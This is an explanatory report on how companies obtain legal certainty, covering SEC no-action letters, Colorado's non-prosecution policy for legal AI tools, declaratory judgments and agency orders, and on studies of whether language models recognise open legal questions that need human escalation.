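As with tax rulings, lawyers read the published letters to learn what the staff would accept. They cited old letters in new requests, and the letters came to serve as precedent. Altiorem's *Shareholder proposals and corporate governance in a season of regulatory uncertainty* dates the process to 1945 and describes it as a neutral, low-cost forum for developing precedent under the rule. Private firms also enforced that precedent. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a leading proxy adviser, expects a company that excludes a proposal on ordinary-business grounds to explain why any relevant SEC or court precedent does or does not apply.

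Critics object that SEC staff were making law without asking the public. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule change and take comments first, but the staff could change what a rule meant in practice by issuing a bulletin and deciding requests accordingly. In November 2021 they withdrew three earlier bulletins on shareholder proposals without the usual consultation. In February 2025 they moved the other way and rescinded guidance that had favoured shareholders, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) recounts. The wording of the ordinary-business exclusion did not change in that time. Requests to exclude proposals rose from 269 in the 2024 season to 378 in 2025, probably in part because companies expected a more favourable reading.

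Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, argues in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4* (2026) that state law should determine what shareholders can vote on, and that decades of federal decisions have kept the states from developing their own law on the subject. On this view, the informal answers were so convenient that nobody sought formal ones.

The argument for no-action letters is that they were quick, cheap and easy to revise. A&O Shearman's *SEC ends shareholder proposal no-action relief process* calls the procedure "relatively straightforward and inexpensive". Lawsuits were a poor substitute because companies have so little time between receiving a shareholder proposal and printing their proxy materials. If SEC staff made a mistake, they could correct it the next season without rewriting the rule.

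The criticism is more convincing against the bulletins than against the letters, because a bulletin could change the outcome of every later dispute for people who never had a chance to object. Each letter settled a single dispute in which both sides could argue. But the staff needed some general policy to issue hundreds of letters quickly and consistently, so the two are hard to separate.

### How the SEC withdrew

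The staff withdrew in two steps. On November 17, 2025, the Division of Corporation Finance, which handled the requests, said it would stop giving its views on most of them for the season from October 1, 2025, to September 30, 2026. The SEC (2025) cited the backlog after a long government shutdown, the many other filings that needed prompt attention, and the extensive guidance already available. The change also applied to requests companies had already sent in.

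Companies still had to notify the SEC and the shareholder before leaving out a proposal. If a company declared without qualification that it had a "reasonable basis" for the exclusion, the staff would still send a letter saying they did not object. They based this letter solely on the company's declaration and took no view of its reasons.

The staff still took requests on one question, whether a proposal was a proper subject for shareholders under state law. In a speech that October, Atkins had suggested that Delaware companies might be able to exclude non-binding proposals on this ground, and had expressed "high confidence" that the staff would accept the argument. Most shareholder proposals are non-binding, so a successful request would have put most proposals at Delaware companies in doubt. No company made one, perhaps because none wanted to be the one to cause that.

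On August 14, 2026, the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026) ended all remaining replies to these requests, including the no-objection letters and the answers on state law, "effective immediately, unless and until the Division announces otherwise". The division wanted its staff to concentrate on reviewing companies' filings, some of which the law requires them to review, and again pointed to the existing guidance. It also noted the SEC's long-standing position that it did not have to reply to these notices. Companies must still send the notices, now through an online form.

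A month later the SEC proposed to abolish the rule itself. In *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), the SEC says it now believes that the rule exceeds the agency's authority, that the original reasons for it have not held up well, and that it forces the agency to make judgments about state law. This was still only a proposal on December 1, 2026, when McRitchie published talking points in *Lobby Day* (2026) for opponents visiting Congress.

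### What companies did without an answer

Companies filed fewer than half as many requests and notices as the season before, although some investors had feared that companies would leave out nearly everything. Gibson Dunn counted 179 requests and notices, including 159 notices that companies submitted after the November statement.

| Outcome of companies' requests and notices | 2025 season | 2026 season |
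|---|---|---|
| Staff agreed, did not object or gave no view | 201 | 166 |
| Staff refused | 89 | 0 |
| Company withdrew the request | 75 | 13 |
| Still pending on July 1 | 13 | 0 |
| Total | 378 | 179 |

The total fell by 199 between 2025 and 2026. Refusals account for 89 of that drop and withdrawals for 62, while the number of proposals that companies could exclude without staff opposition fell by only 35. This suggests that companies mostly gave up on their weaker arguments, although the withdrawal figures are not fully comparable because, as Gibson Dunn notes, some companies in 2026 reached a deal with the shareholder and never formally withdrew their notice.

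The share of proposals that companies excluded barely changed, and counts differ on whether it rose or fell. Gibson Dunn reports a rise from 25% to 26%, and the Society for Corporate Governance (2026) reports a rise from 22% to 24%. Diamond, Donahue and Young (2026), in *SEC Staff Will No Longer Issue No-Action Guidance*, cite a count in which the share fell from 24% to 22%, and take the result as a sign that the market could regulate itself. A report by the Shareholder Rights Group also found that companies seemed more cautious about excluding proposals, according to Mondaq's *Shareholder Rights Group Report Recaps 2026 Shareholder Proposal Season*.

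A steady rate does not show that companies left out the right proposals, because nobody ruled on most of them. Altiorem reports that exclusions fell disproportionately on novel and revised proposals. One would expect trouble with these, since old letters help least with new questions.

Shareholders also submitted 20% fewer proposals, and the share that concerned corporate governance rose from 28% to 47%. Requests in 2026 were down 53% from 2025, but 2025 was unusually busy, and the fall from 2024 was 33%. Most importantly, companies could still get a no-objection letter. About 95% of their notices contained the declaration needed to obtain one, so they evidently valued a letter even when nobody had assessed their reasons. If the rule is still in force then, the 2027 season will be the first without any letters.

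### Arguments that no official would assess

The staff had said that a company need only give its reason for excluding a proposal, but most companies kept writing full legal arguments. In a memo of January 27, 2026, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb reported that 75 of the 80 new notices it reviewed still argued the merits in much the same form as the old requests. Four gave only the basis for exclusion and the rule behind it. By July, Gerber and Gim found that most notices still looked like the old requests, though perhaps shorter. More than 80% relied on a single ground, whereas companies used to include as many as they could.

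Shareholders deciding whether to sue would also see these arguments in the notice, as would proxy advisers. One adviser, ISS, warned that it might treat a poorly explained exclusion as a failure of governance and, in rare cases, recommend votes against directors. It made one such recommendation, against the chair of a governance committee, and reversed it after the company explained its reasons more fully.

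Companies that excluded shareholder proposals faced little private discipline. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition of investors, published a list of roughly 20 companies that it accused of using weak or meritless arguments. But most governance committee chairs at companies that excluded proposals won more than 90% of the vote. Where support was lower, Gerber and Gim usually found a more likely cause than the exclusion, such as shares with unequal voting rights.

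### Six lawsuits

Shareholders sued six companies over exclusions in 2026. Gibson Dunn and Gerber and Gim describe how the cases went.

| Company | Who sued | What the proposal sought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | New York City pension funds | Workforce diversity data | Settled; AT&T included the proposal |
| PepsiCo | An individual associated with the animal rights group PETA | Action on animal treatment in the supply chain | Settled; PepsiCo included the proposal |
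| Axon | Nathan Cummings Foundation | Disclosure of political contributions | Settled; Axon agreed to make disclosures for five years |
| Chubb | As You Sow | A report on recovering climate-related losses from third parties | Judge refused an injunction on March 31 |
| UnitedHealth | Fonds des Missions | A report on the effects of the company's acquisitions | Judge refused an injunction on April 15 |
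| BJ's Wholesale Club | New York State's pension fund | Reporting on deforestation risks | Judge granted an injunction on April 22; BJ's included the proposal |

AT&T settled nine days after the pension funds sued. The New York State fund won its injunction but withdrew its proposal before the meeting, so shareholders never voted on it. One of the two shareholders who lost their motions then dropped the case. The other amended its complaint, and the company's motion to dismiss it was still pending in July 2026.

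The courts did not replace the staff as a source of guidance. All three judges who ruled were deciding whether to grant emergency relief, and Gibson Dunn points out that the parties in the BJ's case had not fully developed some important arguments. A company unsure whether it can exclude a deforestation proposal might once have received a staff reply to its own request, but now it has one preliminary decision from Massachusetts to consult.

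Suing also takes money. Five of the six plaintiffs were institutions, but individual investors had submitted most of the excluded proposals, and one of them, John Chevedden, had submitted about 45%. Gerber and Gim think that companies may need to worry only about lawsuits from institutions. When the staff rejected 89 requests from companies in 2025, the shareholders in those disputes did not have to hire a litigator, but an individual with an equally good case in 2026 had to go to court or give up.

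Some investors found another way to put pressure on companies, though it too is mainly for investors with money. After BJ's obtained a no-objection letter for excluding a proposal on greenhouse gas emissions, Trillium Asset Management threatened to submit several proposals under the company's bylaws and campaign for them at its own expense. BJ's agreed to include the original proposal.

### Depending on a channel that someone else can close

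No-action letters were informal, which made them quick to issue and also quick to end. The staff only had to post a statement to stop answering questions about Rule 14a-8, whereas the SEC has to publish a proposal, analyse its costs and benefits, and take public comments for 60 days to abolish the rule itself. Companies had some warning that this could happen. In January 2015, after the SEC's chair ordered a review of one exclusion, the staff announced that they would give no views on it for the rest of the season (SEC, *Division of Corporation Finance Will Express No Views*, 2015).

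An operator that builds an escalation route around a regulator's letters risks the regulator no longer issuing them. The regulator may run short of staff, as the SEC said it had, or decide that the questions are outside its role. The operator needs to know what its agent will do when no answer comes. Under Rule 14a-8 the default was clear, because companies could go ahead without a letter and bear the risk themselves. They had lawyers to judge that risk, and about half of them, in effect, decided not to file. An agent built to wait for a letter might wait forever, while one built to treat silence as permission would go ahead even when its legal case was weak.

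The no-objection letters of 2026 suggest a less obvious way for the process to fail. The channel appeared open and the regulator kept issuing letters, but each letter relied on the company's own assurance. A busy internal legal team could likewise start approving whatever an agent describes as reasonable. An auditor would need to check whether the team had examined the agent's reasons, because the number of approvals would look normal even if it hadn't.

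The SEC could have saved staff time without closing the channel. A petition described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform* asks the SEC to restore the letters in full or, failing that, to limit them to notices that shareholders contest or to significant policy questions. The narrower option would probably have preserved much of the benefit while sparing staff from reviewing exclusions that nobody disputes.

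### No-action relief for AI products

Several kinds of regulator could offer similar assurances to companies selling AI systems. The most detailed recent proposal concerns AI tools that help people with legal problems. Every American state restricts the practice of law by non-lawyers, but there is no accepted definition of practising law. It may be lawful for a tool to explain an eviction notice but unlawful for it to tell the tenant how to respond. Enforcement is rare and unpredictable, and some developers limit what their tools do because they fear it.

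*Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* (Bednarz, Byram and colleagues, 2026) suggests that regulators say in advance what they will not take action against. The toolkit, published in September by the Institute for the Advancement of the American Legal System (IAALS) and the Duke Center on Law & Tech, compares two main ways of doing so. A no-action letter covers one tool or provider, on facts that the provider submits, which might include who will use the tool, its safeguards, how it handles complaints and when it sends users to a human. A non-prosecution policy covers everyone who meets its published conditions, and nobody has to apply.

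Colorado adopted the first general policy of this kind in September 2025. The state's rules expressly treat running a "bot" that interactively provides services involving legal judgment as unauthorized practice, unless a lawyer does it. The office that enforces those rules now says it will generally not prosecute if the provider meets a series of conditions:

- A lawyer supervises the work, or serves as compliance officer and enforces quality controls.
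- The provider states clearly that it is not a lawyer or law firm, discloses its privacy policies, and gets users to acknowledge both points.
- The tool stays away from matters that could lead to imprisonment, apart from evictions, and from those that may involve a child's safety or the ending of someone's parental rights.
- There is no evidence of specified misconduct, such as promising results or failing to take reasonable steps against invented cases.

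When the toolkit appeared, the policy was in force as a pilot that can last at most three years. The policy is too new to judge by its results.

Colorado's policy has much the same legal limits as an SEC letter. The state's regulator says that the policy lacks the force of law and creates no safe harbor, and reserves the right to change it. A company could still be prosecuted in another state over the same tool. Private parties can also sue, as the insurer Nippon Life did in March 2026, when it brought the first lawsuit accusing the maker of a general-purpose AI tool, OpenAI, of practising law without authorization. Bednarz and colleagues admit that some companies will stay out of a market where a policy like Colorado's is their only protection. They still expect such a policy to encourage other companies to enter, and recommend it as a temporary measure while states work on changing the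 rules.

These assurances cover a product, not an agent's individual decisions. A provider that meets Colorado's conditions has good reason to think it can offer a divorce tool there, but that doesn't establish whether a particular user should sign a particular settlement. The tool can also move outside the policy during a conversation, for instance if a user who wanted help dividing furniture mentions that a child is in danger. The regulator has set that boundary in advance, but the tool or its supervising lawyer still has to notice when a conversation crosses it.

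## When a court or agency will declare the law before anyone acts

A no-action letter does not prevent private lawsuits, such as Amazon's suit against Perplexity over its shopping agent. A court can bind a private opponent. In the United States, someone who fears a lawsuit can sometimes sue first and ask for a declaratory judgment, which states the parties' rights without ordering anyone to do anything. Some federal agencies can issue a similar ruling, called a declaratory order. Federal courts, however, will not issue a declaratory judgment until there is a real dispute.

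### What the Declaratory Judgment Act allows

In the 1920s a tenant in Chicago wanted to replace an old auditorium with a modern commercial building. The tenant believed the lease allowed this, but one of the landlords disagreed, and the tenant wanted to know who was right before demolishing anything. In 1928 the Supreme Court refused to decide the case because nobody had wronged the tenant or threatened to. It added that federal courts had no power to merely declare the parties' rights, as the Court recalled in *MedImmune, Inc. v. Genentech, Inc.* (2007).

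Congress gave federal courts that power in 1934 with the Declaratory Judgment Act. Its main provision, *Creation of remedy* in the U.S. Code, lets a court declare a person's rights in "a case of actual controversy", even if that person could not get damages or an injunction. The declaration has the force of a final judgment, and the loser can appeal. If the loser ignores it, the winner can ask the court for an order.

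Congress could not have left out the "actual controversy" requirement, because the Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Declaratory Actions*, part of an archived manual for government lawyers, warns that the procedure is not for hypothetical, academic or theoretical problems. The Act also says that a court "may" declare rights, so judges can decline even when the dispute is real.

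### The policyholder who would not sue

Edwin Haworth had five life insurance policies with Aetna, worth $40,000 in total, that excused him from paying premiums if he became totally and permanently disabled. He stopped paying on four of them in 1930 and 1931 and on the fifth in 1934, each time saying that he was disabled. Aetna replied that he was not disabled and that the policies had lapsed. If Aetna was right, it owed $45 on his death. Otherwise, all five policies were still in force and Aetna already owed him disability payments.

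In *Aetna Life Insurance Co. v. Haworth* (1937), Haworth kept sending Aetna sworn claims but never sued. Aetna had to keep more than $20,000 in reserve, and its witnesses might die or disappear before he sued, so Aetna sued him for a declaration. Two lower courts held that there was no controversy to decide, but the Supreme Court reversed them.

Chief Justice Hughes's opinion in *United States Reports, Volume 300* (1937) requires a definite and concrete dispute between parties with opposed legal interests, which a court can end with a conclusive decree. Aetna, the insurer, and Haworth, the policyholder, had taken firm and incompatible positions on contracts they had already signed. Haworth objected that his health might change. Hughes answered that the case depended on Haworth's health when he stopped paying, which was fixed. It also didn't matter that Aetna had sued rather than Haworth.

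The IRS ordinarily refuses to rule when the facts are in dispute, but Hughes described resolving such disputes as everyday work for a court. A court is therefore one of the few places to seek a ruling when the legal answer depends on disputed facts.

### Does the asker have to break the rule first?

MedImmune made Synagis, a drug that prevents respiratory disease in infants and young children. In 1997 it signed a licence with Genentech that covered an existing patent and a pending application. The application became a patent in December 2001, and Genentech wrote that it expected royalties from March 2002 because the patent covered Synagis. MedImmune thought that the patent was invalid and that Synagis did not infringe it. But Synagis brought in more than 80% of its sales revenue, and if MedImmune stopped paying and lost in court, the court could triple the damages and stop it from selling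 the drug. So it paid under protest and sued for a declaration.

The lower courts dismissed the claim because, under the appeals court's precedent, a licensee that keeps paying has no reason to fear a lawsuit, so there is nothing to decide. The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one. Justice Scalia reasoned that MedImmune had removed the threat only by giving in to it. The court had long let people challenge government threats without first defying them. It had heard cases from a landowner who wanted to lease farmland to a foreigner despite a state law against it, and from a man who wanted to hand out leaflets at a shopping centre, though neither had gone ahead. Scalia saw no reason to treat threats from private companies differently, and concluded that nobody has to "bet the farm" before asking a court about rights that someone is actively contesting.

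Genentech compared the licence to an insurance policy, arguing that MedImmune's royalties had bought it immunity from lawsuits and that it now wanted to attack the patent while keeping the immunity. Scalia replied, it seems correctly, that a promise to pay royalties is not a promise never to challenge the patent, and that if the licence did forbid a challenge, Genentech would win on that ground, but the court could still hear the case. Justice Thomas, the lone dissenter, objected that MedImmune was asking for an advance ruling on matters that belonged in some future lawsuit.

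The decision left MedImmune with some risk. The court did not say whether a licensee that keeps paying still owes royalties during a successful challenge, and it let the trial judge consider declining the case as a matter of discretion.

### How close is close enough?

The test in *MedImmune* is whether the dispute has "sufficient immediacy and reality", and the court admitted that its cases do not draw a bright line. Haworth had made formal claims over several years, and Genentech had demanded money by a certain date. The Chicago landlord had only voiced disagreement in a private conversation a year before the lawsuit.

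A court will probably turn away a company that wants a judgment mainly for reassurance. In 1952 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to give a Utah carrier a declaration to keep on hand in case the state commission ever tried to regulate it. Even a company already in conflict with a regulator can sue too early. The natural gas trader TOTAL Gas & Power sued the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for a declaration that only federal district courts could decide whether the company had violated the Natural Gas Act and impose penalties. An appeals court held that the claims were not ripe, in an opinion reprinted in the company's *Petition Appendix* (2018).

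*Bypassing Agency Adjudication* (2026) explains that a plaintiff may be able to go straight to court when an agency's unfinished action violates a statute or the Constitution, but that judges have narrowed this route with timing rules since the 1930s. Scalia suggested that threats from private parties may be the easier cases because they raise no question of a federal court interfering with a state's enforcement of its own laws.

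### Why tax questions are mostly excluded

The original Act had no exception for taxes, but the current version excludes most federal tax disputes. A taxpayer who wants certainty before a deal has to ask the IRS for a private letter ruling. Otherwise, the taxpayer can usually go to court only after the IRS has demanded more tax or refused a refund.

In 1976 Congress made an exception for organisations seeking tax-exempt status, such as charities. After applying to the IRS, they can ask the Tax Court, the federal district court in Washington or the Court of Federal Claims to declare whether they qualify. This makes sense because donors who want a deduction will stay away from a new charity while its status is in doubt, long before it has a tax bill to dispute. A narrower exception covers certain tax questions in bankruptcy.

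### Declaratory orders from agencies

Congress gave federal agencies a similar power in 1946. Section 554(e) of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies operate, lets an agency issue a declaratory order "to terminate a controversy or remove uncertainty". The second purpose lets an agency go further than a federal court can. The agency can tell a business how the rules would apply to a deal it is still considering, even if nobody has threatened legal action.

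The section does not restrict who may ask for a declaratory order. Usually someone files a petition, but an agency can also act on its own initiative. The order binds the agency and the named party on the assumed facts and gives everyone else non-binding guidance, according to *Declaratory Orders* (2015) by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. The agency can change its position in a later proceeding if it explains why. It can also decline to issue an order. The petitioner can challenge an order or a refusal in court, but review is limited.

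ACUS nevertheless found a "persistent reluctance" among agencies to use these orders. Its recommendation drew on a report by law professor Emily Bremer. She found only five agencies with formal procedures for declaratory orders and only two that issued them regularly, FERC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), according to The Regulatory Review's *Increasing Agency Use of Declaratory Orders* (2015). The binding effect that makes an order valuable to a business also exposes the agency to review in court, so agencies preferred informal guidance.

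Bremer considers the fear exaggerated because courts had begun to review informal guidance in much the same way. Agencies can also limit which requests they accept. FERC reserves declaratory orders for narrow and novel legal questions, and the Federal Maritime Commission will not issue one if the critical facts are unstated, contested or likely to change. ACUS recommended that agencies publish their procedures, let interested people comment, answer within a reasonable time and briefly explain any refusal.

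A declaratory order from an agency offers less protection against private lawsuits than it once seemed to. A federal statute restricts unsolicited advertisements sent to a "telephone facsimile machine", and recipients can sue the sender, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v McKesson Corp.* (2025) explains. In one such lawsuit, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that an FCC declaratory ruling on how the statute applied to online fax services did not bind the trial court. The FCC had issued the ruling in response to a petition from a company outside the lawsuit. Judges in such cases must interpret the statute themselves while giving the agency's view "appropriate respect", according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation* (2025). A year earlier, the court had abandoned its long-standing practice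 of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. ACUS had relied on that practice when it recommended declaratory orders. An operator whose agent contacts customers could still ask the FCC what the rules require, but a favourable answer might not protect it from a customer's lawsuit.

### Canada's courts answer governments

Canadian courts give advisory opinions through a procedure called a reference. Under Canada's *Supreme Court Act* (1985), the Governor in Council, in practice the federal cabinet, can refer important questions of law or fact to the Supreme Court. The cabinet can ask what a statute means, whether it is constitutional, or whether a legislature has a particular power, even if nobody has used or proposed to use that power. Provincial governments can refer questions to their own courts of appeal in the same way, according to the Centre for Constitutional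 Studies' *The Reference Procedure* (2012). Lawyers argue both sides in writing and in person, and the court gives reasons, much as in an ordinary appeal.

On October 22, 2013, Canada's federal cabinet asked the Supreme Court whether Marc Nadon, a judge it had just appointed to one of the court's Quebec seats, was eligible for the job (*Reference Re Supreme Court Act*, 2014). The court's docket, *In the Matter of Section 53 of the Supreme Court Act* (2014), shows that the judges heard argument on January 15 and answered on March 21, 150 days after the cabinet asked. They found that he was not eligible, an answer the cabinet could have sought before appointing him.

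Only governments can start a reference, so a Canadian company that runs a shopping agent could at most try to persuade a government to ask on its behalf. References avoid the American problem of having to wait for a dispute, but only for a small group of governments that choose their questions carefully. A court that had to answer every company's hypothetical questions would need some other way to limit how many it received.

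### What an operator would have to show

An AI agent cannot ask a court for a declaration in its own name, because the law does not treat it as a person that can sue. The operator has to bring the case and must have a live dispute with an identifiable opponent.

Perplexity's dispute with Amazon shows when a company can ask a court to declare the law. Before Amazon objected, Perplexity would have had nobody to sue over whether its Assistant's purchases broke the hacking statute. Once Amazon formally told Perplexity to keep the agent off its site, the two companies disagreed about a specific, existing product. Perplexity could then have switched the Assistant off on Amazon and asked a court to declare it lawful. *MedImmune* suggests that switching it off would not have ended the controversy, because Perplexity would have been responding to Amazon's threat.

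A shopper who wanted a kettle would be in a weaker position, because Amazon had threatened the company, not the shopper. The wording of the question also matters. A court could consider whether this Assistant, working in a described way through a user's own account, violates a named statute as Amazon alleges, but "May AI agents use websites whose owners object?" is hypothetical.

An agent should report any sign that an opponent has appeared, such as a letter of objection, a demand for payment or a notice that a site has blocked the agent. This may be the evidence that turns an abstract worry into a dispute a court can decide, and the agent may well see it before any human does.

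### Is a court worth the trouble?

A judge must hear from an opponent who is motivated to find the weak points in the asker's case. This is an advantage over the SEC's 2026 no-objection letters, which relied on the company's own assurance. The judge usually gives reasons, so the operator can work out whether the answer still applies when the product changes. The loser can appeal, as Perplexity did successfully, and the final judgment binds the opponent.

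However, litigation is expensive. Like a request for a tax ruling, it draws attention to the doubtful point, and it may provoke an opponent who would otherwise have dropped the matter. An operator that loses is bound by the judgment. The judge may also decline to answer after the operator has paid to argue that there is something to decide.

Delay is the most serious objection for an AI agent. In MedImmune's case, the courts had settled only that the company was allowed to sue five years after the patent issued. Perplexity's appeal against a preliminary order took nearly five months. Federal rules let a judge speed up a declaratory case, but a contested lawsuit can easily last two years or more, and longer if there is an appeal. These figures roughly indicate which decisions could wait.

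| Decision | How long it can usually wait | Could a court answer in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Buying one kettle | Minutes | No |
| Sending a filing due next month | Weeks | Only through emergency relief, which rarely settles the question |
| Launching a shopping feature | Months | Perhaps a first ruling, but probably not an appeal |
| Building a business on one reading of a statute, or signing a ten-year licence | Years | Often |

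An agent deciding on a single purchase can therefore rule out going to court. Its operator might still sue over the feature that makes a million such purchases, if it can do without the feature or pay for permission until the case ends. MedImmune could keep selling Synagis while it sued because it could pay the royalties. A small company whose only product is a shopping agent may not survive if it has to keep that agent away from the largest shop for two years.

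## Can an AI agent tell when a legal question is open?

An agent often meets a legal question before any lawyer or court can look at it. Every escalation route therefore assumes that the agent will notice the questions it should not settle itself. If Perplexity's Assistant had treated "accessed" as an ordinary word with an obvious meaning, it would have had no reason to alert anyone. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models often miss such questions, although most test something slightly different, such as whether a model notices that a rule needs judgment or that the right answer is missing.

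### Checks and judgments

Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check whether the firm met the deadline, but someone has to judge whether a conflict is "material". *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether models can tell these two kinds of condition apart. It used 832 conditions from six collections, including the EU AI Act, guidance from FINRA (which oversees American brokerage firms) and the rules of a working credit agent. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 each labelled every condition as either checkable by a fixed procedure or requiring judgment. Repeats with different instructions and wordings brought the total to about 22,000 labels.

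Rhodes used Cohen's kappa to measure how far two models agreed beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Out of 231 conditions from the AI Act and FINRA, Llama called 145 checkable and GPT-4o called 41 checkable. Both called 39 conditions checkable and 84 not checkable, so they agreed on 123, or 53.2%. If each model had assigned the same number of each label at random, they would have agreed on about 41.8%. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, so here it is (53.2 − 41.8) / (100 − 41.8), or about 0.20.

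Across all pairs of models, kappa was between 0.20 and 0.50 on this regulatory text, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 on clear cases, such as formatting instructions that a program can verify. Part of the gap arises because two models that use a label at very different rates cannot reach a high kappa. GPT-4o and Llama may even have ranked the conditions similarly but used different cutoffs. But an agent has to use some cutoff, and the choice of model would have changed the result for about half of these conditions.

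If a model treats the three-day deadline as a matter of judgment, the operator pays for an unnecessary model call and can see the cost. But if it treats "material" as something a program can check, the program might pass every disclosure that mentions any conflict. The system would then record that the firm complied, although nobody had assessed this, and the question would never reach a human.

On regulatory text, Llama made this dangerous mistake on 37% of the conditions that needed judgment, Sonnet on 22% and GPT-4o on 1%. But on the credit agent's own rules, GPT-4o made it 71% of the time, more often than any of the other three models. Rhodes suggests that these rules look mechanical because they name database fields, such as one recording that a customer's consent was logged. That field doesn't show whether the customer really consented. The word "accessed" could mislead a model in the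 same way, because it looks like something a server log would settle.

These error rates are less certain than the agreement figures. A model, not a lawyer, produced the reference labels for the regulatory text. For the credit agent, the labels came from the rule set's own grading method, which classed only 24 conditions as needing judgment, and 20 of those were mixed cases that could have been classed as checkable. Rhodes also had one person sort 53 whole FINRA rules without seeing the models' labels. Agreement was again low (kappa 0.34 to 0.48), but every model erred towards caution. The models wrongly called 3% to 18% of the judgment rules checkable and 45% to 85% of the checkable rules judgments. The study is therefore better evidence that models separate the two inconsistently than that they usually make the more dangerous error of treating judgments as checkable.

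A rule can also require judgment without raising an open question. Applying "reasonable care" takes judgment, but no competent lawyer would argue that a driver who was texting at twice the speed limit had met that standard. An agent that escalated every judgment would send people many easy questions.

### When the right answer is missing

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested whether models notice when none of the available answers is right. Each of 5,314 items showed a passage from an American court opinion that cited an earlier case, with the description of that case's holding removed. The model had to pick the holding from a list of five. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none".

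The six generative language models in the test still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. For one passage, in which a court declined to invent a remedy that looked fairer in hindsight, all six chose the same wrong holding.

Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, TypeSafe's Jev, picked a wrong holding on 30% of the items with no right answer. But it also abstained on 26% of the items that did have one, compared with 4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the generative models. Compared with Gemini, Jev made about 130 fewer wrong picks on items with no right answer but abstained needlessly about 800 more times, or roughly six times for each wrong pick avoided.

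The number of extra needless abstentions for each wrong pick avoided depends on how often the answer is missing, which was nearly a third of the time in this test. If it were missing only once in twenty questions and the error rates stayed the same, Jev would abstain needlessly more than fifty extra times for each wrong pick it avoided. Most of an agent's legal questions are plain cases, so an operator should expect more needless abstentions per avoided error in use than in a benchmark.

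*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on South Korean fire-safety law. Each question required two linked provisions, such as a rule about floor area and the separate decree defining it. When the researchers withheld the second provision and told models to say if they could not determine the answer, the models did so only 43% to 72% of the time. Some may have remembered the missing provision, since GPT-4o answered two thirds of the questions correctly with no documents at all. But further training on legal texts made two models better at answering with full information and worse at abstaining without it, so a model specialised in law will not necessarily be more careful.

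More reasoning does not reliably help either. As Demir notes, *AbstentionBench* (2025) covered twenty datasets and found that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining. A small reasoning model that Rhodes added later wrongly classified 92% of the credit agent's judgment conditions as checkable.

Newer models do better, some by much more than others. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model in Demir's test, picked a holding in 86% of the items with no right answer. Among models available in October 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 81%, GPT-6 Luna in 67% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 38%. These are the cheaper models in their makers' ranges, and Demir ran them with reasoning on but at its lowest setting. Larger models with more time to reason might do much better. But operators may well choose a cheap, fast model for an agent that has to screen every purchase for legal doubt, so these results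 are relevant to practical use.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as abstaining. *AbstentionBench* counts an answer that expresses high uncertainty as abstaining. The instructions in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) count any legal conclusion as an attempt to answer, even one with many caveats. The second approach suits agents better, because an agent that concludes a purchase is "probably lawful, though courts may differ" and then makes it has acted on that conclusion despite the caveat.

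A model can also become vaguer without abstaining. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) found that when models could decline to cite Taiwanese law, three of them largely stopped naming exact articles, but 85.7% of their replies still referred to legal authority in phrases like "under the relevant provisions". An escalation route triggered only when the agent writes "I am not sure" would miss these replies.

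### Choosing a reading without noticing

When a question is open, a model may pick one defensible answer without mentioning the others. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) calls this "ambiguity collapse". It discusses an American insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT, which answered yes without qualification, though other prompts produced the opposite answer. Someone who saw only one of these replies would not have known that the question was open.

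*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models interpret the same rule differently. The study adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote to guide its Claude models, and asked five other models whether chatbot replies complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the scenarios. For a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of them. Most statutes are less vague than that rule, so models would probably disagree less about them.

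He et al. treat this disagreement as a problem to reduce. On the five most contested rules, the models were generally more consistent when all of them were told to interpret the rule the same way, for instance narrowly or broadly. Gur-Arieh et al. object that the disagreement may reflect several reasonable readings, and that making the models agree would only hide them.

Disagreement between models is evidence that a legal question is open, and an operator who starts by giving every model the same interpretive instructions will lose some of that evidence. Once a human has answered an escalated question, every copy of the agent should apply the answer in the same way.

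Rhodes found that such agreement can be misleading. With detailed instructions and worked examples, the four models disagreed on 34% of AI Act conditions, down from 65%. But where the instructions produced new agreement on regulatory text, the models matched the reference labels only 58% of the time, compared with 89% where they had agreed without help. Labelling all the newly agreed conditions checkable would have been right 75% of the time. With eight different but equally correct examples, the new agreement was right 76% of the time, so the result depended heavily on which examples were used.

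### Five signals of an open question

An operator can use several signals besides the agent's own statement that a question is open, and these signals fail in different ways.

| Signal | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Doubt that the model reports when asked | Confident mistakes, and open questions with a predictable answer |
| Disagreement among models | A reading that only some models favour | Mistakes that all the models share |
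| Stability under rewording | Answers that depend on phrasing | A doubtful reading that the model always chooses |
| Arguing both sides | Questions with a persuasive case for each answer | The difference between a good argument and a good advocate |
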